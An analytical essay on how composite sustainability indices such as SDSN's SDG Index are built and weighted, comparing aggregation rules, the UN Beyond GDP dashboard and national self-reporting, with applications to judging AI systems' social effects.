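Anyone who combines health, inequality and pollution into one score has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The UN avoids that decision by publishing no overall score for countries. SDSN's unofficial SDG Index does include an overall score, and because its method is public, anyone can work out which trade-offs it contains.

### From raw figures to a score out of 100

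The 2026 index uses 101 indicators for every country. Their units, such as deaths, tonnes of carbon dioxide and shares of seats in parliament, cannot sensibly be added together, so SDSN rescales each indicator to a score from 0 to 100. This requires a best and a worst value for each one.

The best value comes from the SDGs where they state one, such as zero poverty. Otherwise SDSN uses universal access or zero deprivation, or a level based on science, such as zero net carbon emissions. If none of these applies, it takes the average of the five best countries. The worst value is the point that only the worst 2.5% of results fall below. The formula is

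$$x' = \frac{x - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}} \times 100$$

In the 2019 edition, the bounds for maternal mortality were 814 and 3.4 deaths per 100,000 births, and the average country had 165.8. A country at that average would score

$$\frac{165.8 - 814}{3.4 - 814} \times 100 \approx 80$$

SDSN describes such scores as the percentage of the distance covered from worst to best. A score of 80 for maternal mortality sounds good even though it corresponds to 165.8 deaths per 100,000 live births, more than twice the limit in target 3.1.

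SDSN also gives 0 to any country beyond the worst value and 100 to any country beyond the best. The country with the highest maternal mortality in the 2019 data had 1,360 deaths per 100,000 births. It could have cut that rate by 40%, to 814, and still scored 0. The cap keeps a few extreme results from compressing the other countries' scores into a narrow range, but it also means that progress in the countries with the worst results may not change their scores.

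A scale that depends on the worst performers can also make other countries look better than they should. The India Forum (2025) criticises other sustainability indices because a country that consumes three times what the Earth can sustain may look good beside one that consumes five times the sustainable amount. On a scale from one Earth (best) to five (worst), the first country would score 50 out of 100. If the worst countries consumed nine Earths, the same consumption would score 75. SDSN limits this problem by keeping its bounds fixed between editions, according to the 2019 audit by Papadimitriou and colleagues.

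After rescaling, SDSN averages the indicators within each goal and then averages the 17 goals:

$$I = \frac{1}{17}\sum_{g=1}^{17}\left(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{k=1}^{n_g} x'_{gk}\right)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of indicators under goal $g$.

### Hidden weights

When every goal has the same weight, an indicator counts for less if its goal has more indicators. In 2019 the health goal had 14 indicators and the inequality goal had one, so each health indicator made up about 0.4% of the index and the inequality indicator made up 5.9%.

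The bounds affect the weights too. The inequality indicator was a Gini coefficient on a scale of 1 to 100, with bounds of 63 and 27.5. Lowering it by one point raised a country's overall score by

$$\frac{1}{17} \times \frac{100}{63 - 27.5} \approx 0.166$$

while one fewer maternal death per 100,000 births raised it by

$$\frac{1}{17} \times \frac{1}{14} \times \frac{100}{814 - 3.4} \approx 0.00052$$

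One Gini point was thus worth as much as preventing about 320 maternal deaths per 100,000 births. This overstates the imbalance somewhat, because a country that makes childbirth safer will usually improve on other health indicators too. Even so, probably no one would propose that exchange rate, which is a by-product of how many indicators each goal had and how widely countries differed on them.

Giving every indicator equal weight would not solve the problem, because health would then count 14 times as much as inequality. Adding an indicator also changes the weights. The 2026 edition added one on online government services to the goal on industry and infrastructure, so every other indicator under that goal now counts slightly less.

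Correlations between the goals also affect how closely the overall score tracks each one. Countries with good health care tend to have good schools, clean water and reliable electricity, so these goals tend to raise or lower a country's score together. In 2019 the health goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the overall index, while the goal on ocean life had a correlation of −0.01, even though both had a nominal weight of one seventeenth.

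*The Unsustainable Development Index*, a 2026 reanalysis of SDSN's scores, calculates how much each goal contributes to the differences between countries. If $S_g$ is the score on goal $g$ and $I$ is the overall index, that share is

$$T_g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_g, I)}{17\,\mathrm{Var}(I)}$$

The 17 shares add up to 1, but a share can be negative. This happens when countries with high scores on that goal tend to have low scores overall, as with responsible consumption (Goal 12) and climate action (Goal 13).

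The 2019 audit found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.68 between responsible consumption and the overall index. The responsible consumption goal counts household waste, discarded electronics and pollution per person, including some pollution that imports cause abroad, and people in rich countries generate more of all these. Denmark ranked first overall but 143rd on responsible consumption, while the Central African Republic ranked last overall but second on climate action. *Behind the numbers*, a summary of the audit by Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker, adds that the index is also not generally representative of the goals on life below water and life on land. Finland, Sweden and Denmark lead the 2026 ranking, but they too face significant challenges on all four environmental goals, according to the Sustainable Development Report (2026).

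Statisticians sometimes try to avoid choosing weights by deriving them from the data. Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the combination of goals along which countries differ most. In the 2025 scores, this combination accounts for 55% of the variation between countries. It has health, schooling and industry at one end and responsible consumption and climate at the other. The method cannot determine which end is good, so the analyst still has to make that value judgement. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.97 with SDSN's if the analyst chooses the end with health, schooling and industry, and −0.97 if the analyst chooses the other.

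### Four ways to combine scores

SDSN's formula uses the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad\qquad G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n}$$

A minimum rule uses only the lowest score. Under a veto rule, a country fails if any protected score is below a set floor, however good its other scores are. The rules differ in compensability, which is how far a good score on one dimension can offset a bad score on another.

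Suppose country A scores 95 on health, 95 on education and 32 on the environment, and country B scores 70 on all three.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 66 | 70 | B |
| Minimum | 32 | 70 | B |
| Veto with a floor of 50 | Fails | Passes | B |

With the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain on any dimension offsets a one-point loss on any other, but with the geometric mean, a point counts for more on a dimension with a lower score. Country A scores 95 on health and 32 on the environment, so a one-point gain on the environment offsets a loss of about three points on health.

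The geometric mean still allows a good deal of compensation. If country A raised its environment score from 32 to 39, it would overtake country B again, despite its far worse environment. The auditors call this mean "non-compensatory", but "less-compensatory" is more accurate. Caperna uses that term in *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides from the auditors' own research centre.

The choice of mean also changes what a government gains by fixing its weakest area. In one of Caperna's examples, a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. An extra point raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount whether it goes to water or sanitation. It raises the geometric mean by about 4% if it goes to water and 20% if it goes to sanitation, so a government that wanted a better score would start with sanitation.

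This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean, and the UN's Human Development Index, which covers life expectancy, schooling and income, switched to it in 2010. But Nakamura (2023) points out in *A Note on Possible SDGs Index Rankings* that the formula breaks down when any score is zero, because the total is then zero however well the country does elsewhere. The 2020 goal scores that Nakamura analysed include zeros for poverty and for inequality, and SDSN's cap makes such zeros more likely.

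An analyst could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend heavily on the number chosen. The geometric mean of 100, 100 and 1 is about 22, and replacing the 1 with 0.1 lowers it to 10. *Tracking the SDGs in an 'integrated' manner* (Biggeri, Clark and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different index intended to overcome the problems of both means.

The minimum rule allows no compensation, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A country with scores of 32, 95 and 95 ties with one that has 32, 33 and 33. SDSN's index allows full compensation, but the colour-coded ratings published alongside it allow very little, because they use a milder version of the minimum rule. SDSN rates each goal on the country's two worst indicators, and gives a red rating only if both are red and a green one only if both are green.

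### How much the ranking depends on the formula

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the 2019 index by recalculating it 4,000 times. Each time, they randomly chose whether to include a group of statistically awkward indicators and whether to combine the goals with an arithmetic or a geometric mean. They also varied the weight of each goal by up to 25% in either direction.

For the average country, 90% of the results fell within a range of about 13 places, out of 162 countries. (The audit's annex labels the same ranges as 95%.) Denmark and Sweden stayed first and second. Singapore ranked 66th in the published index, but its range ran from 43rd to 100th, a span of 57 places. Bosnia and Herzegovina's range spanned 49 places. The auditors think these two ranges were so wide because the countries had especially uneven scores.

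Switching to the geometric mean and changing nothing else moved the average country by about four places. Bosnia and Herzegovina fell 27 places, Singapore 26 and Cuba 18.

The auditors called the ranks "fairly robust". They advised readers to ignore differences of two or three places but said a difference of ten could be meaningful. They also suggested that SDSN consider the geometric mean, though they noted that it is harder to explain and changes most ranks only slightly. SDSN still uses the arithmetic mean and publishes a comparison of the two online.

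This verdict is reasonable for the changes the auditors tested, but those were fairly small. The auditors did not vary the best and worst values, and they changed no goal's weight by more than a quarter. So none of the 4,000 versions reflects the view that climate change matters three times as much as industry.

Nakamura tested a much wider range of formulas on the 108 countries with a score for every goal. He kept the goals equally weighted but allowed any formula in which a higher goal score always raises the combined score and each extra point adds no more than the one before. The arithmetic and geometric means both qualify, and so do formulas that come very close to the minimum. For each country, he calculated the best and worst rank that any of these formulas could produce.

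Sweden could not rank below 8th, but Norway could rank anywhere from 6th to 81st. In the audit, Norway's range was only 3rd to 14th. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Nakamura used a later edition and fewer countries, but most of it probably comes from Nakamura's formulas, which penalize a single bad score more severely. Norway's bad score was on climate action, which in the 2019 edition included emissions from exported fossil fuels.

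Some comparisons between countries hold whichever of these formulas is used. To find them, an analyst compares two countries' lowest scores, then the sums of their two lowest scores, then of their three lowest, and so on. If one country's total is at least as high as the other's every time, every formula in Nakamura's family ranks it at least as high. For countries A and B in the table, the totals are 32 against 70, 127 against 140, and 222 against 210. B leads in the first two comparisons and A in the third, so the formulas disagree about which country does better.

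In Nakamura's results, the worst possible ranks of Japan and South Korea are better than the best possible ranks of China and Vietnam. These results resemble the incomplete ranking that Korinek and Balwit accept for social welfare. They still depend on equal weights and on SDSN's rescaling, which Nakamura takes as given.

### Vetoes for the environment

*The Unsustainable Development Index* uses SDSN's 2025 scores to test what happens when good results elsewhere can no longer make up for high consumption and emissions. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean is not enough, because it moves individual countries but leaves the overall order almost unchanged. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.99.

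Stricter rules require minimum scores, or floors. For climate, the paper starts from a carbon footprint limit of 2 tonnes per person, roughly an equal share of the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C. It finds the climate score that about 90% of the countries within that limit exceed, then rounds it down to set a floor of 95. A similar calculation, starting from 6.3 tonnes of materials per person, gives a floor of 80 for responsible consumption.

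In the milder version, a country that misses a floor loses points in proportion to the shortfall. The method compares countries in pairs and converts the size of the lead on each goal into a number between 0 and 1. Spain does better than Peru on 12 of the 17 goals, and the average is 0.633 for Spain and 0.367 for Peru. But Spain scores 65 on responsible consumption, 18.6% below the floor, so it loses 0.186 and ends with 0.447. Peru loses 0.007 and ends with 0.360. This shrinks Spain's lead from 0.27 to 0.09.

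The hard veto goes further and gives a country that misses either floor a zero in any comparison with a country that meets both.

| Method | Rank correlation with the arithmetic index, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.99 |
| Soft minimum, dominated by the lowest score | 0.79 |
| Penalty in proportion to the shortfall | 0.72 |
| Hard veto | −0.30 |

Only 35 countries meet both floors. Most of them are poor, and none is high-income. Finland drops from 1st to 25th, the United States to 95th and Australia to 100th. The new ranking's correlation with the original is −0.30, far from the −1 of a full reversal, though the paper describes the ranking as inverted. The veto applies when two countries are compared, and the final ranking adds up the results of all the pairs, so a country can lose to every country that passed and still rank well by beating the others. Finland is 25th, so at least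 11 of the 35 countries that passed must rank below it.

Peru fails because it scores 94.3 on climate, less than one point below the floor. A hard veto treats Peru and Australia the same in any comparison with a country that passed. The proportional penalty distinguishes between them, which is a strong argument for using it when nobody knows exactly where the floor should be.

The hard veto also creates a new distortion, because countries with better health and less poverty tend to rank lower under it, with correlations of about −0.4 for each. Many countries pass because their people are too poor to consume much, which is not what governments meant by sustainable development. Adding a veto for extreme poverty would fix that, but it would probably disqualify many of the 35. The result would describe the world fairly, but it might leave almost no countries to rank.

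### Formulas for flourishing

Ruan and colleagues combine their six dimensions of flourishing with a weighted sum:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j D_j, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_6 = 1$$

Here $D_j$ is the score on dimension $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight society gives it. The formula is an arithmetic mean with adjustable weights, so it is fully compensatory.

Suppose a group of workers scores 60 on each of six equally weighted dimensions. Their employer introduces an AI system that raises their financial score to 90 and lowers their relational score to 40, perhaps because they are paid more but now work alone. The weighted sum rises from 60 to 61.7, so the system appears to have improved their lives. The geometric mean stays at 60, because 90 × 40 equals 60 × 60. The minimum falls to 40, and a veto with a floor of 50 would reject the system.

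It would be unfair to judge the framework by the weighted sum alone, because a later section of the paper adds safeguards. A company should normally expand its use of an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- Total flourishing rises relative to what would have happened without the system.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
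- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about causes.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

The method is a weighted sum with vetoes, and the result depends mostly on the vetoes. In the example, a relational threshold of 50 would block the system, but one of 35 would not. The paper sensibly says that thresholds should come from public participation, ethical and legal requirements, and the particular context, not from the company alone. But it doesn't propose numbers, so it leaves the hardest decision for later.

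Above the thresholds, a gain in one score can also still fully offset a loss in another. If the relational score fell from 90 to 51, it would still pass a threshold of 50 despite losing 39 points. The condition about groups could catch this, but only if someone had decided how large a loss is unacceptable. Limiting how far a score may fall, as well as how low it may end up, would solve this problem.

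Two other formulas in the paper need similar care. Return on Flourishing divides the change in flourishing by the resources invested:

$$RoF = \frac{\Delta F}{C}$$

Ranking projects by the ratio of benefit to cost can favour small ones. A project that adds 0.1 points of flourishing at a cost of 1 has a return of 0.1, while one that adds 10 points at a cost of 200 has a return of 0.05. A company that used this ratio would rank the first project higher, although the second adds 100 times as much flourishing.

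Ruan and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could pursue a combination of profit (or engagement or output), $\Pi$, and flourishing, $F$:

$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

They expect $\beta$ to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the main aim. But the weights mean little until profit and flourishing are on a common scale. If a company measured profit in thousands of dollars instead of millions, the profit term would become 1,000 times larger. The formula also doesn't require $\alpha$ to shrink as $\beta$ grows, so profit could still dominate when $\beta$ equals 1. This formula illustrates why the paper warns against letting a system maximise a single number in a way that overrides people's rights.

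The Flourishing AI Benchmark instead takes the geometric mean of its seven dimensions and sets no floor. This makes it stricter than the weighted sum alone but more lenient than the weighted sum with its safeguards. If one of a model's dimensions rose from 60 to 90 and another fell from 60 to 40, like the workers' scores in the example, its overall score would stay the same.

The geometric mean also rewards developers most for improving the lowest-scoring dimension. With seven dimensions, raising a score from 35 to 45 adds about 3.7% to the total, while raising one from 80 to 90 adds about 1.7%. In the first evaluation, faith and spirituality was among the lowest-scoring dimensions. The incentive to improve it is useful if models do serve religious users badly, but it will misdirect developers' effort if the graders just mark that dimension more harshly.

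When a score combines dimensions with a geometric mean, the result also depends on whether the evaluator averages across people or across dimensions first. Suppose one person scores 90 on health and 10 on relationships, and another scores 10 and 90. Averaging across people first gives the group 50 on both dimensions and a geometric mean of 50. Taking each person's geometric mean first gives both people a score of 30, so the group also scores 30. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference. Ruan and colleagues define flourishing for each person before combining scores across people. This order is better because an AI system that improves some people's health but damages other people's friendships has not given anyone a balanced life.

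### Choosing a formula for AI

A combined score for AI would probably have an imbalance like the one in the SDG Index. Companies can easily supply figures on adoption, time saved and output, and these are likely to rise together. If each had its own dimension, they would drive the total as health, schooling and industry do in the SDG Index. Loneliness or loss of autonomy might have one indicator each, and could even correlate negatively with the total. Before publishing a score, its designers should therefore calculate how each dimension correlates with the total. They should also state the score's trade-offs plainly, such as how many hours of saved work make up for a given rise in loneliness, so that they can change the weights if the trade-offs are hard to defend.

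Choosing the best and worst values takes more care for AI than for countries. Averaging the top five performers to set the best value works tolerably well for roads or universities, which change slowly. But the top five AI models can change within months, so a model could lose points without getting any worse. If the designers fixed the bounds instead, the leading models might soon all score 100. Bounds based on people's lives would last longer, since "every pupil can read" is a sensible best value whichever model the school uses.

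The designers should also publish the best and worst rank that each system could get under a broad family of formulas, as Nakamura does for countries. If one AI tutor ranks above another under every formula, a school can choose it with some confidence. If a tutor's rank ranges from 3rd to 40th, the school should look at where the tutor did badly.

Vetoes make sense for a few serious harms, such as encouraging suicide, that most people would agree no amount of saved time can make up for. For less serious harms, or where the right floor is uncertain, a penalty that grows with the shortfall avoids treating a score just below the floor like one far below it. In both cases, the designers should set the floors before anyone sees the results, since a company whose product scores 48 has a reason to argue for a floor of 45.

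## A single index or a dashboard

An index like SDSN's combines its indicators into one score, while a dashboard shows them side by side and leaves readers to combine them. People who agree on almost everything else about measuring progress disagree about which to publish. They include the 14 experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2025 to find measures that could complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces.

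### The case for one number

Supporters of a single index usually argue from GDP's success. GDP is one figure, published every quarter, and anyone can see whether it went up. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the experts' work and found several writers worried that policymakers will keep using GDP out of convenience unless an equally clear measure competes with it.

SDSN's team uses its ranking to get attention. The 2026 Sustainable Development Report lists among its main messages that China has climbed 14 places and India 18, while the United States has dropped five. An opposition politician can use a sentence like that the same day, and a hundred separate indicators could not produce one. The team also ranks countries by their support for the UN, and puts the United States last. Ranking puts pressure on laggards, though probably not on the US government, which declared its opposition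 to the SDGs in 2025. Ranks also have to be read with some care, because a country can climb when those above it slip.

*Beyond the twin transitions*, written by researchers for the EU agency Eurofound, argues that dashboards "often operate in policy silos", so that the health ministry follows the health figures but nobody looks at all the indicators together. Some economists want to go further and replace GDP as the main measure of national success. *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with a headline figure called Gross National Sustainable Development.

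### The case against it

The oldest complaint about a single index concerns trade-offs like the one in the 2019 SDG Index, where one point of income inequality counted as much as about 320 maternal deaths per 100,000 births. The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP agrees with the critics, calling equal weights "essentially arbitrary" in *Counting What Counts* (2026). But the group doesn't think the alternatives are easy either, because weights from a panel depend on who is on it, and weights based on what people say they would give up are hard to estimate.

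Roberto Bissio argues in Social Watch's *BS/SDG Index* (2019) that the SDG Index adds little new information, because its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the much narrower Human Development Index. A correlation of 0.91 means that one index accounts for about 83% of the variation in the other, so Bissio overstates the overlap when he writes that someone could forecast a country's SDG ranking "with 91 percent precision". Still, 83% is a lot for an index that is supposed to cover oceans, climate and justice as well. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the two indices also agree on which countries are improving.

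Bissio also repeats a 2009 warning from a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. A driver needs to know the car's speed and how much fuel is left, and a meter that added the two would be useless. This is a strong argument against adding present well-being to sustainability, because a country can raise its income today by cutting down its forests. It is weaker against combining health with schooling, because both describe how people are living now.

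### Harm done abroad

A spillover is an effect that one country's activities have on another. If a Danish family buys a phone made in Asia, the factory's pollution and worker injuries appear in the statistics of the country where the factory stands, not in Denmark's.

SDSN gives each country a separate spillover score. In 2019 the score included tax havens, arms exports and workplace accidents in making imported goods, and it counted aid as a benefit to others. Social Watch found a correlation of −0.5 between the spillover scores and the overall index, so countries that ranked higher tended to do more harm elsewhere. SDSN's team drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same scores, because countries with similar incomes had very different spillovers, which suggested that a country could reduce its harm abroad without becoming poorer. Both conclusions can be right, because a correlation of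 −0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Deciding which country is responsible for a given harm is also hard. The 2019 index counted the carbon in exported oil, gas and coal against the exporter, even though the country that burned the fuel was already counted as emitting it. Because the index measured these exports per person, Ecuador's figure was about four times that of the United States, the world's largest producer of fossil fuels. Small trading economies such as Luxembourg and Singapore had the worst spillover scores for a similar reason. Per-person figures are useful for comparing moral responsibility, but someone deciding where to start reducing the harm needs the totals.

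The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concluded that no comprehensive measure of spillovers exists yet. It wants one published alongside its own indicators, which mostly describe conditions inside a country, and suggests that the World Bank or a similar body start developing a method in 2027.

A national measure of AI's benefits would have this problem from the start. Suppose a company in California sells a system that replaces call-centre workers in Manila. The profits would raise American incomes and the lost jobs would raise Philippine unemployment, but neither country's dashboard would connect the two. An AI measure should therefore also group effects by product, wherever the people affected live.

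### The UN's dashboard of 31 indicators

In arguing for looking beyond GDP, the experts point to cases where GDP grew while other measures of progress did not improve. In Northern America, for example, GDP per person grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and was falling even before the pandemic. The experts propose a four-part dashboard to show both kinds of trend.

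| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, reading and mathematics, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Natural assets, trust in other people |

Close to half of the indicators come from the SDGs, so many countries already have the data. The experts tried to include only outcomes, so they left out what they call enablers, such as technology and research. The environment appears in three of the four parts: as a limit, as the air and water people use now, and as a stock for the future. This is meant to prevent a "sustainability mirage", in which new machines or better skills offset the loss of nature in a single total.

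The experts still wanted a headline number. They point out that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. Nora Lustig, who co-chaired the group, told governments that "a single companion number to GDP" would be a powerful summary, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. But the group could not agree on one and offered two illustrations instead.

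The first adjusts household income for inequality. A simple version uses the Gini coefficient, $G$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fixed reference value, $G_0$:

$$\text{adjusted income} = \text{income} \times \frac{1 - G}{1 - G_0}$$

Suppose the reference Gini is 0.36. A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.46 drops to about $16,900, while one with $18,000 and a Gini of 0.28 rises to about $20,300 and ranks higher. The second illustration starts from the same figure and reduces it further wherever health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. Researchers have decent estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life, but not for most other dimensions. A rich enough country could also still rank above others despite the penalty for dirty air.

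Both options mostly describe how people live now, so they respect the 2009 warning against combining current well-being and sustainability in one number. But the expert group, which also included Stiglitz, says a headline number should ideally reflect the whole dashboard, and that would mean including sustainability.

The experts write that judging AI's merit to society by GDP alone would be "myopic", since AI could bring faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time. None of the 31 indicators is about AI. The closest is the share of people with digital skills, which the experts admit does not fully capture who gains from digital technology and who is at risk. Leaving AI out is mostly a strength. If chatbots make people lonelier or put them out of work, the indicators for loneliness and underemployment should change, whichever product is responsible. But the indicators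 won't identify the cause, and they may change late, because data for several of them currently arrives two to four years after the events it describes.

### Where the negotiations stand

Governments began discussing the proposal on 7 May 2026, the day of its launch, and much of the argument was about access to finance. A group of middle-income countries wants the new measures to inform decisions about who gets cheap loans and aid, because a country's average income can disqualify it even when many of its people are poor. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said this should not be the dashboard's main purpose. Pakistan asked how the indicators would be "interpreted, weighed, and used" if they were to influence access to finance.

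More than 160 governments, organisations and others then sent in written views. Opinion is still divided on a headline number, according to the resulting paper, published in September (United Nations, 2026). Some want none, some want a few and some want a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, who plan to hold discussions by theme and then negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to finish before the SDG summit in September 2027 and leave the choice of indicators to the UN Statistical Commission.

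Agreement on the dashboard looks more likely than agreement on a single index. George Gray Molina, an economist at the UN Development Programme, said in July that many people had hoped for a single index and that one might evolve later (IISD, *Beyond GDP*, 2026). Without waiting for an agreement, Mexico has matched its existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators, and the United Kingdom already reports on 59 of its own and considers them when it weighs the costs and benefits of policies.

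### Is progress on track?

Both an index and a dashboard need a separate rule for judging whether an improvement is fast enough, and the bodies that monitor the SDGs use different rules.

Take an invented country where 50% of people had safe drinking water in 2015, 70% in 2020 and 80% in 2025. The target is 100% by 2030. One method measures the distance left, as a share of the original gap:

$$D = \frac{100 - 80}{100 - 50} = 0.4$$

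The country has closed 60% of the gap, which sounds respectable, though two thirds of the time has gone. The other method divides the current pace by the pace now required. If $x_s$ is the share with safe water in an earlier year $s$, then

$$R = \frac{(80 - x_s)/(2025 - s)}{(100 - 80)/(2030 - 2025)}$$

The required pace is 4 percentage points a year, and the answer depends on where the assessor starts counting.

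| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the gap is left? | 20 of 50 points | 40% |
| Is the pace since 2015 fast enough? | 3 points a year against 4 | 75% of the required pace, reaching 95% of people in 2030 |
| Is the pace since 2020 fast enough? | 2 points a year against 4 | 50% of the required pace, reaching 90% of people in 2030 |
| Is the figure moving the right way? | Up 10 points in five years | Yes |

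A press office could use these three figures to claim significant progress, and a critic could use them to say that progress is at half the speed required. Even the projections may be too hopeful, since the last villages to get safe water are often the most remote.

Measuring distance also tends to favour countries that started close to the target, while measuring pace favours those that started far away and moved fast. A country stuck at 99% access to safe water would count as stagnant under a pace rule, even though it has almost reached the target. A country at 40% that gains 12 points a year would be exactly on track, although most of its people still lack safe water.

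Eurostat's *Frequently asked questions* describes a method that looks mainly at whether an indicator has moved towards or away from the objective, and how quickly. On that basis, one past edition of its report found that the EU had made progress "towards almost all goals" over five years, according to a summary reposted as AE4RIA's *Sustainable development in the European Union*. SDSN's verdict on the environmental goals is harsher, even for the Nordic countries that lead its ranking. Both verdicts can be true, because a country can be moving towards a goal and still be a long way from it.

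*How Is Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals Measured?* (Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues, 2020), by members of SDSN's team, compares four reports on the EU, including SDSN's own. The number of indicators ranged from 77 to 132. The OECD measured trends from 2005, the Italian alliance ASviS from 2010 and SDSN from 2015. SDSN and the OECD compared countries with preset targets, Eurostat did so only in part, and ASviS had no targets and set the 2010 level to 100. When a target has no number, somebody has to supply one before anyone can calculate a country's distance from it or the pace required to reach it, so these choices were partly forced on the organizations.

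Lafortune and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to three causes: the use of preset targets, the inclusion of harm done abroad, and the use of unofficial data to fill gaps, especially on biodiversity. They conclude that there is no single "correct" way to assess progress. That is fair, but it leaves a government free to quote the most favorable assessment. It would help if every monitor published the current level, the remaining distance to the target, and the pace of progress together, and chose its starting year before seeing the results.

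### What a dashboard leaves undecided

A government can also choose which indicators on a dashboard to cite. If each of the 31 indicators improved or worsened at random, the government could expect about 15 improvements to cite and its opponents about as many declines, all of them true. An index makes this selective reporting harder because it combines good and bad results in one figure. A dashboard could offer some of the same protection if governments had to report the same indicators every year, starting with those that had worsened.

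A dashboard's more serious weakness is that it leaves the trade-offs to its users. A development bank with enough money for ten countries has to put some ahead of others. If it consults a dashboard, it will still weigh health against income and emissions somehow, perhaps without recording how. This is why Pakistan's question was a good one. An index at least makes its weights public, so people can challenge them.

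An index applies the same weights to every decision. A lender worried about a country's resilience to storms has no reason to weight schooling and sea defences as an education charity would. It seems better to publish the indicators separately and require anyone who bases a decision on them to publish the weights or reasons they used. This keeps the trade-offs in the open, which is the main advantage of an index, while allowing the weights to vary between decisions.

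### One decision about an AI system

Companies and regulators often need a single answer about an AI system, such as whether to release it or allow it on the market, but they don't need a single score to reach that answer. Suppose a school authority has tried four AI tutors for a year and compared the classes using each tutor with similar classes that had none.

| Tutor | Average reading score | Reading score of the weakest fifth | Hours a week with classmates |
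|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −2 | No change |
| B | +6 | +4 | −1 |
| C | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| D | +4 | +5 | No change |

Before the trial, the authority set two floors. The weakest readers must not fall behind, and pupils must not lose more than two hours a week of time together. Tutor A fails the first, even though a total score that gave extra weight to average reading would have ranked it first. Tutor C passes both, but there is no reason to buy it because B is better on every measure.

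That leaves B and D, which both meet every floor. B adds two more points to the average, while D adds one more point for the weakest readers and takes away no time with classmates. The authority has to decide which matters more and should write down why. A parent could argue with "we put the weakest readers first" much more easily than with a score of 71 against 69.

Floors suit a regulator even better than a buyer, because a regulator usually only has to decide whether a product is acceptable and can leave schools and patients to choose the best one. Floors also give a rejected company a specific reason that it can check and contest. A company deciding whether to release a product has a harder decision, because releasing it will nearly always be better than not releasing it on some measures and worse on others. The company will therefore have to state a trade-off even after its product has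 passed every floor.

Because of measurement error, a tutor that has no effect on the weakest readers will appear to harm them about half the time, and a strict floor at zero would then reject it. The rule therefore has to specify how certain the evidence must be and who bears the burden of proof. If the possible harm is minor, such as slightly less time with classmates, a regulator could reasonably allow the product until the evidence shows harm. For the gravest harms, the company should have to show that its product is above the floor before anyone uses it.

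## What governments and companies report about themselves

If a company has to show that its product does no grave harm, much of the evidence will come from the company itself. Governments have judged their own progress on the SDGs since 2016 in Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs), which they present each July at the UN's High-level Political Forum. They had presented more than 400 reviews by July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on UN talks. Studies of these reviews criticize omissions more than false statements.

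### How a review is made

A government that wants to present a review writes to the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. It doesn't have to use a form or template. In its handbook, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2024) calls it "highly desirable" for the government to lead the drafting. One ministry or committee coordinates the work. It collects figures from the statistical office and material from other ministries, asks outside groups for comments, and sends the draft to a minister or the cabinet if the country requires their approval. The handbook's checklist includes time to resolve "possibly contentious issues" before the government submits the text.

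The handbook's firm rules are mostly about logistics. The summary may not exceed 700 words, and the report is due a month before the forum. The handbook encourages but does not require countries to cover all 17 goals, consult civil society and describe what has changed since their last review. A statistical annex is optional, and a country that includes one chooses the indicators.

At the forum, a country that has presented before gets 10 minutes, including any video, followed by 15 minutes of questions. Any member state may ask a question, and the groups that represent civil society, business and other interests at the UN get at least one. Ten countries presented on 10 July 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the session that opened with Estonia, the chair asks for discipline and allows "a limited number of questions" by video. A minister can therefore spend the time on easy questions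 and leave awkward ones unanswered.

Afterwards the government may draw up an action plan or report to parliament, but it doesn't have to do either. In July 2026 the forum's ministerial declaration encouraged countries to consider stronger follow-up. Paraguay responded that follow-up and review are voluntary, and that states produce their reviews as an exercise of sovereign rights.

In *Implementing the SDGs*, Fukuda-Parr, Volchkova and colleagues (2023), who are independent advisers on the UN Committee for Development Policy, compare this process with full accountability. They say accountability requires a clear division of responsibilities, explanations from officials of what they have done, and penalties for failure. They consider penalties between states politically impossible, but think the reviews can provide some of the explanation and some peer pressure.

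Making the reviews voluntary has hardly reduced participation. By 2024, 191 countries had presented at least one. Forus, a global network of civil society organisations, names only three countries that had neither presented one nor planned to by July 2025: the United States, Haiti and Myanmar. Governments have mainly used their freedom to choose what they write in the reviews.

### What the reviews leave out

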